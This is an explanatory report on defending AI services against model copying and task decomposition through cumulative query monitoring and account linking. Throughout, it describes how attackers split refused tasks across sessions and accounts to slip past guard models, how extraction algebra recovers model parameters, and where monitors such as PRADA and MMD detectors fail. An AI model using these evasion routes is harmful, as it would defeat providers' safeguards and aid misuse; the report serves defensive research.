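# Monitoring Cumulative Queries and Linking Accounts to Stop Piecemeal Extraction from AI Services

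## What piecemeal extraction is and why checking single requests misses it

Piecemeal extraction means using many individually acceptable requests to get something from a service that its provider would not release in response to a single request. It takes two forms in services that use large language models. In model copying, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train or reconstruct another model. In decomposition, someone splits a task the model would refuse into requests it accepts, then combines the answers. Providers can defend against both mainly by totalling what each user has obtained over time and by linking accounts and sessions to one identity so that each total covers the right person.

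People who run statistical databases have long known the problem. Suppose a company's salary database refuses to show any individual's pay but will report averages. The company has 100 employees, and their average salary is $50,000. A second query asks for the average over everyone except one particular employee, and the answer is $49,800. Anyone who holds both answers can work out the rest: 100 × 50,000 is 5,000,000, 99 × 49,800 is 4,930,200, and the difference, $69,800, is that employee's salary. With n people, an average m over all of them and an average m′ over all but one, the hidden salary is

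n × m − (n − 1) × m′

*Differencing Attack*, a tutorial from the privacy software project OpenDP, runs this calculation on Californian income records and recovers one person's exact income. Each query looks less suspicious than a direct request for that person's income.

Refusing to answer questions about small groups does not prevent piecemeal extraction, because answers about two large groups can together reveal a fact about one person. Wu's lecture notes *Reconstruction Attacks* (2021) give the example of an employer who asks a health insurer how many staff who joined before a certain date have a certain medical condition, then asks again with the date moved by one day. The answers are 417 and 418. If only one person joined on that day, the employer learns that this person has the condition. Answers can also narrow down private information without fully revealing it. Wu shows that a table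 reporting a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44 for three men reduces the possible sets of ages from 341,376 to 30.

A rule that examines one query at a time would allow both the salary averages and the insurer's counts. An AI service that relies on stateless checks, which judge each request without any history, has the same weakness. A stateful monitor judges each request together with earlier ones.

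### Model copying

The copier wants a training set for distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a common and legitimate method that AI developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The company objects to competitors distilling models they don't own.

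*A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure formally. The copier sends inputs x₁ to x_N to the target model M and keeps every pair (xᵢ, M(xᵢ)). The copier then adjusts a substitute model M′ to minimize the total discrepancy between M′(xᵢ) and M(xᵢ) over all N pairs. A query budget caps N, and a provider can lower that budget by limiting how many requests a user may send in a given period. Each pair adds little to the value of the whole collection, so a provider could look at any single answer and find nothing wrong with having given it.

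The idea predates chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied small models from the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. The copies took between 650 and 4,013 queries and agreed with the originals on every input tested. One of their methods closely resembles the salary trick. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of d input numbers into a probability, has d + 1 unknown parameters. The services of the time returned that probability to many decimal places, so each answer supplied one equation, and d + 1 queries were enough to solve for the whole model.

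Nobody can solve for the parameters of a modern language model with a few thousand equations, so copiers train their own models on its answers instead. The number of requests they need depends on how much of the model they want to copy. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,000 queries measurably improved a small model's performance on school mathematics problems. Anthropic alleges that three rival laboratories ran much larger campaigns, of between 150,000 and 13 million exchanges each. The company also approximates a prompt it saw repeatedly, which tells the model it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete reasoning. Many paying businesses would send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated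 accounts.

### Decomposition

Here the attacker wants one finished result, and a handful of answers may be enough. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, built 91 tasks that language models refuse and found that completing them took 365 pieces, about four per task. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, split their tasks into three to nine parts, with a mean of six. A cap on volume can slow a copier who needs a hundred thousand answers, but it does nothing about an attacker who needs only six.

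Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the first broad experimental demonstration with pairs of models. They observed that many malicious tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful part. An adversary can give the difficult part to a strong model with good safeguards and the harmful part to a weak model with poor ones. When the task was to write code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus (then Anthropic's most capable model) and Llama 2 70B (a freely downloadable model from Meta) together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. GPT-4, another language model, judged success, which the researchers list as a limitation, but the gap is large enough to allow for many judging errors. The strong model never produced a malicious output, and nobody circumvented its safeguards.

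Better safety training has not solved this problem. Kothamasu and her colleagues ran models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as agents, which operate software tools on a user's behalf. Six of the seven agents refused between 88% and 96% of the harmful tasks when they received them whole. When the tasks were split into parts, the same six refused between 5.5% and 16.6%, and the share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The researchers also showed each part on its own to three guard models (classifiers that screen text for harm), which labelled about 97% of the parts benign. The researchers designed the tasks to split cleanly, so the figures don't measure how many harmful tasks in general can be split this way.

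### Why a better classifier is not enough

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better stateless check could pick out the pieces. They asked a guard model to separate pieces of questions that leading models refuse from pieces of related questions that those models answer. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful piece above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The guard model scored 0.60. Training it on examples of the attack it would face, a condition that favors the defender, raised the score to 0.76.

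Sun and colleagues explain why there is a limit to this. Many of the pieces an attacker needs are things that other people also need. For their 365 pieces, the researchers collected 11,393 matched benign requests, which are ordinary users' requests for the same information. A provider can't block a piece from the attacker without also turning away those users. The attacker's request and the ordinary user's can be identical word for word and differ only in where the answer goes afterwards. The provider can't learn that from the request itself, so it needs other evidence, starting with what else the same person has asked.

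### How to read the results of a monitor

Two rates describe how well any such monitor works. The detection rate is the share of real campaigns it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent users, requests or time windows it flags. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so researchers usually fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and compare detection rates at that level.

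The meaning of a 1% limit on false alarms depends on what is counted. Khilar aims for an alarm in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign, or about one false alarm every two years. Sun and colleagues also set a 1% limit, but they apply it to matched benign requests. A service that received a million of those a day could wrongly block 10,000 of them daily and stay within the limit.

### Four levels at which to total history

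A session is one conversation or one continuous run of work with a model. An account is the registration under which a customer signs in or pays, and it may hold any number of sessions. A linked group is the set of accounts and sessions a provider can tie together. The coalition is the party that receives and combines the answers, whether or not the provider can link its accounts. A provider would like to total the query history of each coalition, but it can't observe coalitions directly, so it must total by session, account, linked group or the whole population of users.

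Totalling requests within a session is easiest because the earlier messages are already available, but it fails once the user opens a new session. Kothamasu and colleagues measured their low refusal rates with the conversation cleared between parts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads one session at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, it caught essentially every decomposed cyberattack that stayed within a session, but only 20% of those that ran in separate sessions under different accounts. They also describe an espionage operation against thirty targets, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and identified by combining evidence from separate sessions.

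A query total kept for each account carries over when a user starts a new session. It works only if the provider can trace all the queries to a single user, as Brown and colleagues note in their 2025 benchmark. Someone with several accounts breaks that condition, and each account can then look ordinary. Khilar simulated copying campaigns across fifty accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each account sent about 33, which is no more than a typical user sends, and monitors that checked each account separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns. A single copying account can also be hard to tell from a heavy ordinary user by volume. In the simulation in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), the copying account sends about 132 requests a day (four sessions of 33) and the heavy ordinary user about 125 (five sessions of 25). The researchers chose these figures rather than measuring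 real customers, and the two simulated accounts differ clearly in other ways, such as how evenly they space their requests.

With a linked group, the provider adds up requests across accounts that appear to belong together, based on evidence such as a shared payment method or coordinated timing. Sun and colleagues note that a linked group may include only some of one actor's accounts or merge several unrelated users. If the provider fails to link two of an attacker's accounts, it checks each half of the task separately and both pass. Wrongly linking strangers, such as everyone on one office network, can make their harmless requests look like a campaign when added together.

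The broadest option is to ignore identity and look for patterns across all users at once. This usually relies on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Software can then group related requests even when nothing else links the accounts that sent them. But similarity doesn't show whether anyone is combining the answers. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds in which three unlinked groups request pieces A, B and C of a harmful task. In one world the groups pool their answers and in the other they are strangers, but the provider's records are identical.

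This confusion occurs in practice. When Khilar had groups of three or ten innocent accounts run a standard mathematics test against a model, as a customer comparing products might, the monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for real distillation. Monitors can also make the opposite error and miss copying done through relays, intermediaries that forward other people's requests to a model through their own accounts. If a copier collects the answers to those requests, the traffic may be statistically the same as ordinary use, in which case no monitor that relies on the queries alone can tell them apart.

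Even a total over all users covers only one company's records. The attacker that Jones and colleagues studied used two models, one of them freely downloadable, and providers have no log of what someone asks a model running on their own computer.

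## Measuring how much one user has extracted

To total what a user has obtained, a provider must choose what to count. Requests and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are the easiest to count. The provider could instead estimate how much of the range of possible inputs the user has covered, or how much information the answers have revealed about the model. To guard against decomposition, it could keep a ledger of released capabilities, which lists the parts of a dangerous task that each user already has. A good measure would rise only when the user gains something the provider wants to protect.

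### Requests and tokens

Logistic regression, which d + 1 requests can recover in full, shows how badly a request count can miss the amount extracted, because for this model the amount has an exact value. With weights w₁ to w_d and a constant b, the probability p that the service returns for an input x gives the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The user chose x and the service returned p, so only the weights and the constant are unknown. For example, a user can recover a whole model with two features in three requests. If the input (0, 0) returns 0.269, the left-hand side is −1, so b is −1. If (1, 0) returns 0.731, the left-hand side is 1, so w₁ is 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.119, the left-hand side is −2, so w₂ is −1.

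A fourth request would add nothing, and a user who repeated (0, 0) a thousand times would learn only b. How much a user has extracted depends on the number of requests whose equations don't follow from earlier ones. On the models that Tramèr and colleagues built from public datasets, extraction took 41 requests on average and 113 at most. A cap of 1,000 requests a day therefore wouldn't protect these models, since someone could copy the largest one eight times without reaching it. The number of requests needed also doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model that was expensive to build can take as few requests to copy as a cheap one.

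A provider could measure extraction of this model exactly by counting each user's independent equations and reporting the count out of d + 1. This measure is no longer exact if the model or the form of the answers changes. Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 requests to make a near-perfect copy of a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. When services returned only a predicted category, without a probability, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many requests. How much a request reveals depends on the model, the detail in the answer and what the user asked before.

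In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used similar algebra to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. A language model's final layer converts an internal list of h numbers into a much longer list, with one score for every token in its vocabulary. The longer list still holds only h numbers' worth of independent information. The researchers checked this on Pythia 1.4B, a freely available model whose h is 2,048. The independent information in its answers stopped growing once they had collected 2,048 complete lists of scores.

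OpenAI's service didn't return complete lists, so the researchers pieced them together from up to 20 million small requests for ada and 40 million for babbage. The bills came to about $4 and $12. Anyone at the company monitoring only spending would have seen a trivial customer, despite the enormous number of requests. Carlini and colleagues measured their attack in both requests and tokens, since an attacker can sometimes use fewer of one by using more of the other. An attacker could still make that trade if the service capped only one of them.

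The layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered is a small part of a model. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one. OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces after learning of the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers don't list the changes, but most of the defenses they propose limit what an answer reveals rather than the number of requests. For example, the attack was ten times cheaper when a user could both adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities, so a provider could forbid that combination. They also considered a quota on score adjustments for each prompt. To enforce it, a provider would have to store every user's requests and pool them across accounts, which creates privacy risks.

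### Estimating what a user has learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that tracks what percentage of a model each user has extracted. The researchers worked with decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, the endpoint that gives the predicted category. The monitor records each user's requests and the model's answers, and warns the model's owner when a percentage passes a threshold the owner has chosen. The researchers devised two ways to calculate the percentage, one from information gain and one from coverage of the input space.

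For the information-gain estimate, the monitor trains its own decision tree on a user's requests and answers, since the user could do the same. It then checks how well that tree sorts a validation set, a collection of records with known categories that the owner supplies. The yardstick is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the category of a record drawn at random:

Entropy(S) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

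Here pᵢ is the share of records in category i. A tree's information gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy that remains within its leaves, with each leaf weighted by its share of the records. The user's extraction status is

100 × (information gain of the user's tree) / (information gain of the owner's tree)

Suppose a lender's validation set contains 100 past loans, half of them repaid, so its entropy is 1 bit. The tree built from a user's requests sorts the loans into two leaves of 50, each 80% correct, which leaves an entropy of 0.722 bits and a gain of 0.278 bits. The owner's tree produces two leaves that are each 90% correct, for a gain of 0.531 bits. The user's extraction status is 0.278 / 0.531, or about 52%.

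In tests on trees hosted by BigML, this estimate overstated the attacker's progress early in one attack and was more accurate later. It was too high because the monitor's tree used all the information in the answers, while the attacker used only part of it. That error is tolerable in a warning system, since the attacker could go back and use the rest.

Storing every request and retraining trees becomes expensive when a model has many users, so the coverage estimate works from a short summary. For each leaf and each input feature, the monitor keeps only the lowest and highest values the user has asked about. These define a box inside the leaf. If a leaf covers people aged 20 to 60 with incomes up to $100,000, and the user's requests there span ages 30 to 50 and incomes from $20,000 to $70,000, the box fills 20/40 × 50/100, or 25%, of the leaf. The monitor then computes

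extraction status = 100 × Σ pᵢ × (volume of the user's boxes in category i) / (total volume of category i)

where pᵢ is now the share of the training data in category i. This matched the accuracy of the attackers' copies more closely than the information-gain estimate did, though it can't handle features such as nationality that have no numerical range.

The box is a fair measure for a decision tree because a leaf gives the same answer everywhere within its boundaries, so two answers at opposite corners of a box determine everything in between. But with a language model, the answers to two prompts don't determine the answer to a third that lies between them in meaning. Volume is also a poor measure when a space has many dimensions. Khilar used embeddings with up to 384 dimensions in one set of tests. A user who covered 90% of the range in each of 384 dimensions would cover less than a trillionth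 of the volume.

Kesarwani and colleagues extended both estimates to colluding users by searching for the k users whose combined requests give the highest score. Their monitor starts with the highest-scoring user, then repeatedly adds the user who raises the joint score most until the group has k members. For a group of five among 1,000 users, this takes just under 5,000 calculations. Checking every possible group would be impractical because there are more than 8 trillion.

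In one test, ten simulated users attacked the same model at once. After 1,000 requests from each, the coverage estimate of extraction was 28% for a single user, 51% for the best group of three and 69% for the best group of five. An owner who scored users separately and set a warning threshold of 50% would have received no warning. Adding the separate scores would overstate extraction, because the users had learned some of the same things. Three scores of 28% add up to 84%, well above the joint 51%. A joint score therefore has to be calculated from the pooled requests.

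The search always returns a group of k users, whether or not they are colluding. Five honest customers of a popular model could together cover most of it. All ten users in the test were attackers, so the test could not measure false alarms. The researchers also left neural networks, the family that includes language models, to future work.

### Two budgets from database privacy

People who run statistical databases have to keep the same kind of running total, and researchers have given them two ways to do it.

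The older one is query auditing. Before answering a query, an auditor checks whether the new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal an individual's value. For sums and averages, the auditor can check this with linear algebra. In the salary example, where a user asks for the average over 100 employees and then over 99 of them, the auditor writes each query as a row of 1s and 0s that marks who is included. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a single 1, so the user could work out that person's salary, and the auditor refuses the second query. The refusal reveals nothing about anyone's pay because the auditor looked only at the queries.

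A refusal can leak information when the auditor bases it on the true answer. Suppose a user knows that the highest bonus among three managers was $90,000 and asks for the highest among the first two. The auditor refuses if the true answer is below $90,000, because that would show that the third manager received $90,000. It answers if the true answer is $90,000, which doesn't reveal anyone's bonus. A user who knows this rule therefore learns the third manager's bonus from a refusal. The remedy, which database researchers call simulatable auditing, is to refuse whenever any answer that is still possible would disclose someone's value. The user could then have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it, but the auditor also refuses queries whose true answers were harmless.

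The quota that Carlini and colleagues considered has the same flaw. If a provider limited score adjustments per prompt just enough to keep h secret, anyone who found the limit could work out h. The researchers conclude that the provider would have to set the limit independently of h.

Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, puts a number on the loss from each answer. The database's custodian adds random noise to answers so that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A small ε means strong privacy. The rule for combining answers, called composition, follows from multiplying these factors: if two answers carry losses of ε₁ and ε₂, the combined factor is at most

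e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The losses therefore add up, and k answers with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε. A custodian with a total budget of 1 who uses 0.1 on each answer can give ten answers and must then stop. After those ten answers, one person's record can have changed the probability of the results by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72. The rule holds even when a user chooses each question based on earlier answers. If all users draw on the same budget, they gain nothing by pooling what they learn.

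AI providers can borrow the principle that small losses add up and that the total has to cover everyone who might share answers, but they can't borrow the budget itself. Differential privacy hides the influence of any one person's record while preserving the overall patterns in the data, and someone copying a model wants the overall patterns in its answers. Noise strong enough to hide those patterns would make the service useless to customers. Query auditing requires a list of secrets and an exact rule for deducing them from answers. A language model provider has no complete list of what it wants to protect and no exact rule for working out what a set of conversations reveals.

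### A budget for forbidden knowledge

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, adapted the idea of a budget to decomposition. They define impermissible information leakage by how far an adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises. If that confidence is p₀ before the adversary consults the model and p₁ afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

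A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the ratio alone would not distinguish them. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the ratio by p₁ gives a leakage of 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

The researchers tested this measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. Small language models were the adversaries, and the target was a larger model behind a safety filter. With one of these adversaries, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a common jailbreaking method that tries to make the model answer the forbidden question directly. Each attack typically took six exchanges.

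To turn the measure into a guarantee, a provider would average the leakage over the answers its model might give. It would then require this average to stay below a limit for every possible set of k requests and for every adversary it wants to guard against. Nobody can check all those combinations, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a bound from the limit ε on a single exchange:

expected leakage over k exchanges ≤ kε + D

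The term D measures how strongly the answers depend on one another, given what the adversary believed at the start. When D is zero, as it can be if the model's answers are deterministic given those beliefs, the bound adds up like a differential privacy budget. Otherwise the total may exceed kε, because two answers that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together.

Keeping within such a limit is costly. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that returns the model's real answer with probability

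t = ε / L

and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as a blank. L is the most that any single exchange could leak, and t can't exceed 1. If blanks are worthless to honest users, the service keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness on the requests to which the provider applies the mechanism. Suppose L is 0.5 and the provider wants total leakage of at most 1 over 100 exchanges. With D at zero, ε is 0.01 and t is 0.02, so an honest user would receive a real answer to one request in fifty.

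Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism that meets the limit also restricts honest users, though a cleverer mechanism could do better. An honest user can learn much more than ε only if their question differs from the forbidden one, or if the answers strengthen belief in conclusions the provider permits. Users with legitimate questions close to the dangerous ones therefore lose the most.

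A live service couldn't use this measure to track extraction, because the provider would need a list of forbidden questions and their answers, the worst leakage that any request could cause, and each user's confidence at the start. The researchers could read that confidence directly because they ran the adversary's model themselves. Their measure is better suited to testing a model before release.

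### What the same answers are worth to different recipients

The student's starting ability matters just as much in model copying. In experiments from October 2026, Khilar trained small "student" models on collections of mathematics prompts and answers, then measured how much they improved on a test of school mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B could solve about a third of the problems, while SmolLM2-360M could solve only 3.5%.

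| Student model | Requests | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 900 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 3,000 | 10.4 | 0.35 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 10,000 | 15.9 | 0.16 |

According to Khilar, the Qwen model already had the skill and needed only to learn the expected answer format, which took a hundred examples. The SmolLM model had to learn the skill and was still improving at 10,000 examples. A lifetime cap of 1,000 requests would have come too late to affect the Qwen model, but it would have held the SmolLM model to less than half the gain it made from 10,000.

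The content of the requests matters as well as their number. The SmolLM model gained 10.4 points from 3,000 mathematics prompts, but 7.6 when ordinary chat messages replaced half of them. The chat messages taught it no mathematics, so a meter that weighted all 3,000 requests equally would have counted twice as many useful requests as there were.

These are small models, trained two or three times each and tested on 400 problems. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs rather than a live service. The exact gains would probably change with another student model or subject. But one model stopped improving within 100 examples while another kept improving up to 10,000, and that difference is too large to be noise in the test.

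Even a perfect record of the answers a user received wouldn't show how much the user gained from them. The provider can't see a student model that someone trains on those answers. In decomposition, where a user splits a task into smaller queries, a single answer may be all that an expert was missing but of little use to a novice.

### Whether an accepted meter exists

There is no accepted way to measure how much of a language model a user has extracted. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, list this among the field's unsolved problems, noting that current theory can't quantify how much of a model someone could extract under given constraints. The exact counts apply to a logistic regression or to one layer of a larger model, and Kesarwani and colleagues' percentages apply to decision trees.

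A provider that sets a limit on requests or tokens today is making a judgment about risk. Such a limit can still hinder large-scale copying. A ledger of released capabilities suits a dangerous task with only a few parts, all of which the provider can name in advance. In cases between these two, the provider has to look for signs of extraction without knowing how much the user already has.

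## Watching one account's history for signs of extraction

A provider that can't measure how much a user has extracted can still check whether the user's history looks like extraction. Someone copying a model tends to send requests that ordinary customers don't, and someone splitting up a refused task leaves related pieces in the same account. Researchers have built monitors for both. They designed the early copying monitors to protect image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and later adapted the idea to language models.

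### Distances between one client's queries

In the copying methods known in 2018, the copier of an image classifier had few real pictures to send, so it generated synthetic ones, often by making controlled changes to earlier pictures. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built a monitor that detects this control from the distances between a client's pictures. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, come close to a normal distribution (the bell curve). The researchers expected the distances between an ordinary client's pictures to follow much the same pattern, while those between a copier's synthetic pictures would cluster around a few values.

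PRADA keeps a separate record for each client and handles every new picture in four steps:

1. The classifier assigns the picture to a category. PRADA measures the distance from this picture to each one it has stored for the same client and category, and records the smallest distance.
2. PRADA stores the picture only if its smallest distance exceeds a cutoff, set one standard deviation below the average for the stored pictures. This keeps near-duplicates from filling the memory.
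3. Once it has recorded more than 100 smallest distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and runs a Shapiro–Wilk test on the rest.
4. If the test statistic W is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

The Shapiro–Wilk test measures how well a set of numbers fits a normal distribution:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the aᵢ are fixed weights that depend on the sample size. W is at most 1, and a low value means a poor fit. With three distances, the weights are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Evenly spaced distances of 4, 5 and 6 give 2/2, so W is 1. Distances of 2, 2 and 8 give 18/24, so W is 0.75.

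The researchers tested PRADA on a model that reads handwritten digits and another that recognizes German traffic signs. They simulated 30 ordinary clients, each sending 6,000 pictures, and counted every run of 50 queries with at least one alert as a false alarm. On the digit model, a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms and caught all three copying methods tested. PRADA detected two of them after 120 and 130 queries. The third took 5,560 because it began with 5,000 random pictures, and PRADA detected it only after it changed its approach.

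Traffic signs were harder for PRADA. To avoid all false alarms, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.87, and PRADA then missed one of the four copying methods. At 0.94 it caught all four, with false alarms in 0.1% of the 50-query runs, but those runs didn't include an honest client like a self-driving car, which may photograph the same sign repeatedly as it approaches and so produce tight clusters of similar pictures. When the researchers simulated this with 207 approaches of 30 pictures each, the threshold of 0.94 triggered many false alarms.

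An intermediate threshold of 0.90 gave false alarms in 0.6% of the runs and still missed the same method. At that rate, a client who sends 6,000 queries, which make up 120 runs, would trigger 0.72 false alarms on average.

Juuti and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold during a training period when only ordinary clients use the service. The provider would need to be sure that none of those clients is a copier and that later customers will behave like them. The researchers also estimated that a copier who knew exactly how PRADA worked could avoid it by sending at least three to ten times more queries.

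### Comparing an account with expected inputs

PRADA compares a client's queries only with one another. Pal, Gupta and colleagues objected in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) that this works only against attackers who synthesize their queries. Other attackers send real photographs from the web that are unrelated to the classifier's task, which the researchers considered the most potent kind of attack.

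*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) replaced a fixed distance measure with a similarity encoder, a neural network that learns which queries resemble each other. The encoder went through adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network.

VarDetect, Pal and colleagues' monitor, also changed the basis for comparison by checking each user's latest 100 queries against the pictures the provider used to train the classifier. A neural network first compresses every picture into 32 numbers. The researchers trained this network to place the provider's pictures in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so they needed no examples of real attacks. VarDetect then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two collections of points are and is near zero when both come from the same source. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, VarDetect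 raises an alarm.

The researchers gave each copier a budget of 100,000 queries and compared the accuracy of the resulting copies with and without VarDetect, which blocked a copier at the first alarm. They tried three copying methods against three classifiers:

| Classifier | Random synthetic pictures | Altered real pictures | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 25.3% → 7.6% | 84.7% → 75.5% | 81.1% → 12.2% |
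| Traffic signs | 69.1% → 5.2% | 90.4% → 54.1% | 94.0% → 6.7% |
| House numbers | 50.7% → 14.6% | 71.1% → 41.4% | 92.6% → 15.7% |

VarDetect limited a copier using unrelated photographs to a model that was 12.2% accurate, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among the ten clothing categories. But a copier who altered real clothing pictures still got a 75.5% accurate model from the answers received before the alarm. Those early answers were more useful because this copier started with pictures of clothing.

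These results come from a strict threshold of 0.25. In a separate test, that threshold also raised alarms on honest users of the clothing and traffic-sign services who sent categories missing from the training pictures. A threshold of 0.5 accepted the honest users and caught all three copying methods on every classifier, while 1.0 missed copying with unrelated photographs on two of the three classifiers. The workable range is therefore narrow. The test recorded only whether each type of simulated user triggered an alarm, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

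### Windows of language-model traffic

A traffic-sign classifier should receive pictures of traffic signs, so its training data is a reasonable guide to honest use. A general-purpose language model receives requests about almost anything. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore used past ordinary traffic as the reference. Their detector converts queries into embeddings and collects them in windows of 1,500, which can come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. For each window, it calculates

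MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The similarity of two queries is close to 1 when their embeddings nearly coincide and falls toward zero as the embeddings move apart. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within a window and 0.4 within the reference. If the average similarity between window queries and reference queries is 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.0, or zero, and the window looks like ordinary traffic. If that average is 0.2, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.6. A copier's queries can produce a high value even if each query looks ordinary, because the detector compares the whole mix of queries.

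The detector averages this score over 20 reference samples to reduce the effect of chance. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold without any examples of copying. They compared pairs of ordinary samples 1,000 times and chose the value that 95% of the results fell below.

They tested the detector on 14 pairs of query collections, each with one set from a copier and one from normal use. The copiers' queries explored medical knowledge, followed the format of a reading-comprehension test or came from Wikipedia text. The researchers also mixed the two sets to see how small a share of copying the detector could find, and adapted earlier monitors to the same task. The table gives the share of 1,500-query windows that each monitor flagged:

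| Monitor | No copying (false alarms) | 5% copying | 10% copying | 25% copying | 100% copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance, which scores how unusual each query is on its own, found more of the windows with 5% copying, but it also raised false alarms on about one in seven innocent windows, which would make it hard to use. The new detector's false-alarm rate is well below the 5% one might expect from its threshold, probably because a score averaged over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

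The low false-alarm rate may not carry over to individual accounts. In each pair, the innocent windows came from the same collection as the reference, so the simulated honest customer always resembled the average customer. A real customer who sends only legal contracts or chemistry homework could differ from average traffic as much as a copier does. For example, Khilar's innocent accounts raised alarms in about 80% of weeks while running a standard mathematics test. Most of the normal queries also came from datasets for narrow tasks, such as classifying film reviews or news stories. The researchers used real chatbot conversations only for the medical copier, and they restricted those to medicine.

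An account that sends 33 queries a week, like those in Khilar's simulated campaigns, would need about 45 weeks to fill a 1,500-query window. One of the small models in Khilar's training experiments stopped improving after 100 queries. A provider could use a smaller window, but smaller samples vary more by chance, which makes a weak signal harder to detect.

### Scoring users instead of prompts

Detecting decomposition requires a different kind of monitor because an attacker may need only a few answers. Six requests won't noticeably change an account's overall mix, so the monitor has to judge what they could accomplish together. Brown and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2025, in which people applied for jobs under false identities and used a language model for each step of recruitment. A request for a cover letter or a practice interview answer is ordinary, so OpenAI had to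 examine many such requests together to recognize the fraud.

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested whether a monitor could flag users rather than prompts. They simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. Harmful users mixed harmless prompts with pieces of biology questions that leading models refuse, while innocent users sent only harmless prompts.

The simplest monitor gives a language model as many of the user's most recent prompts as it can read at once and asks whether they suggest misuse. Brown and colleagues assumed room for about 30 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. This rolling window worked well when half the prompts were harmful, but each new prompt pushes out the oldest one, however suspicious it was. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, a window of 30 contains no harmful prompts about three-quarters of the time.

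Their alternative is a buffer that holds the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history. A guard model scores every prompt as it arrives. Once the buffer is full, a new prompt enters only if it scores higher than one already there. A second model then reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the provider blocks the user's later requests.

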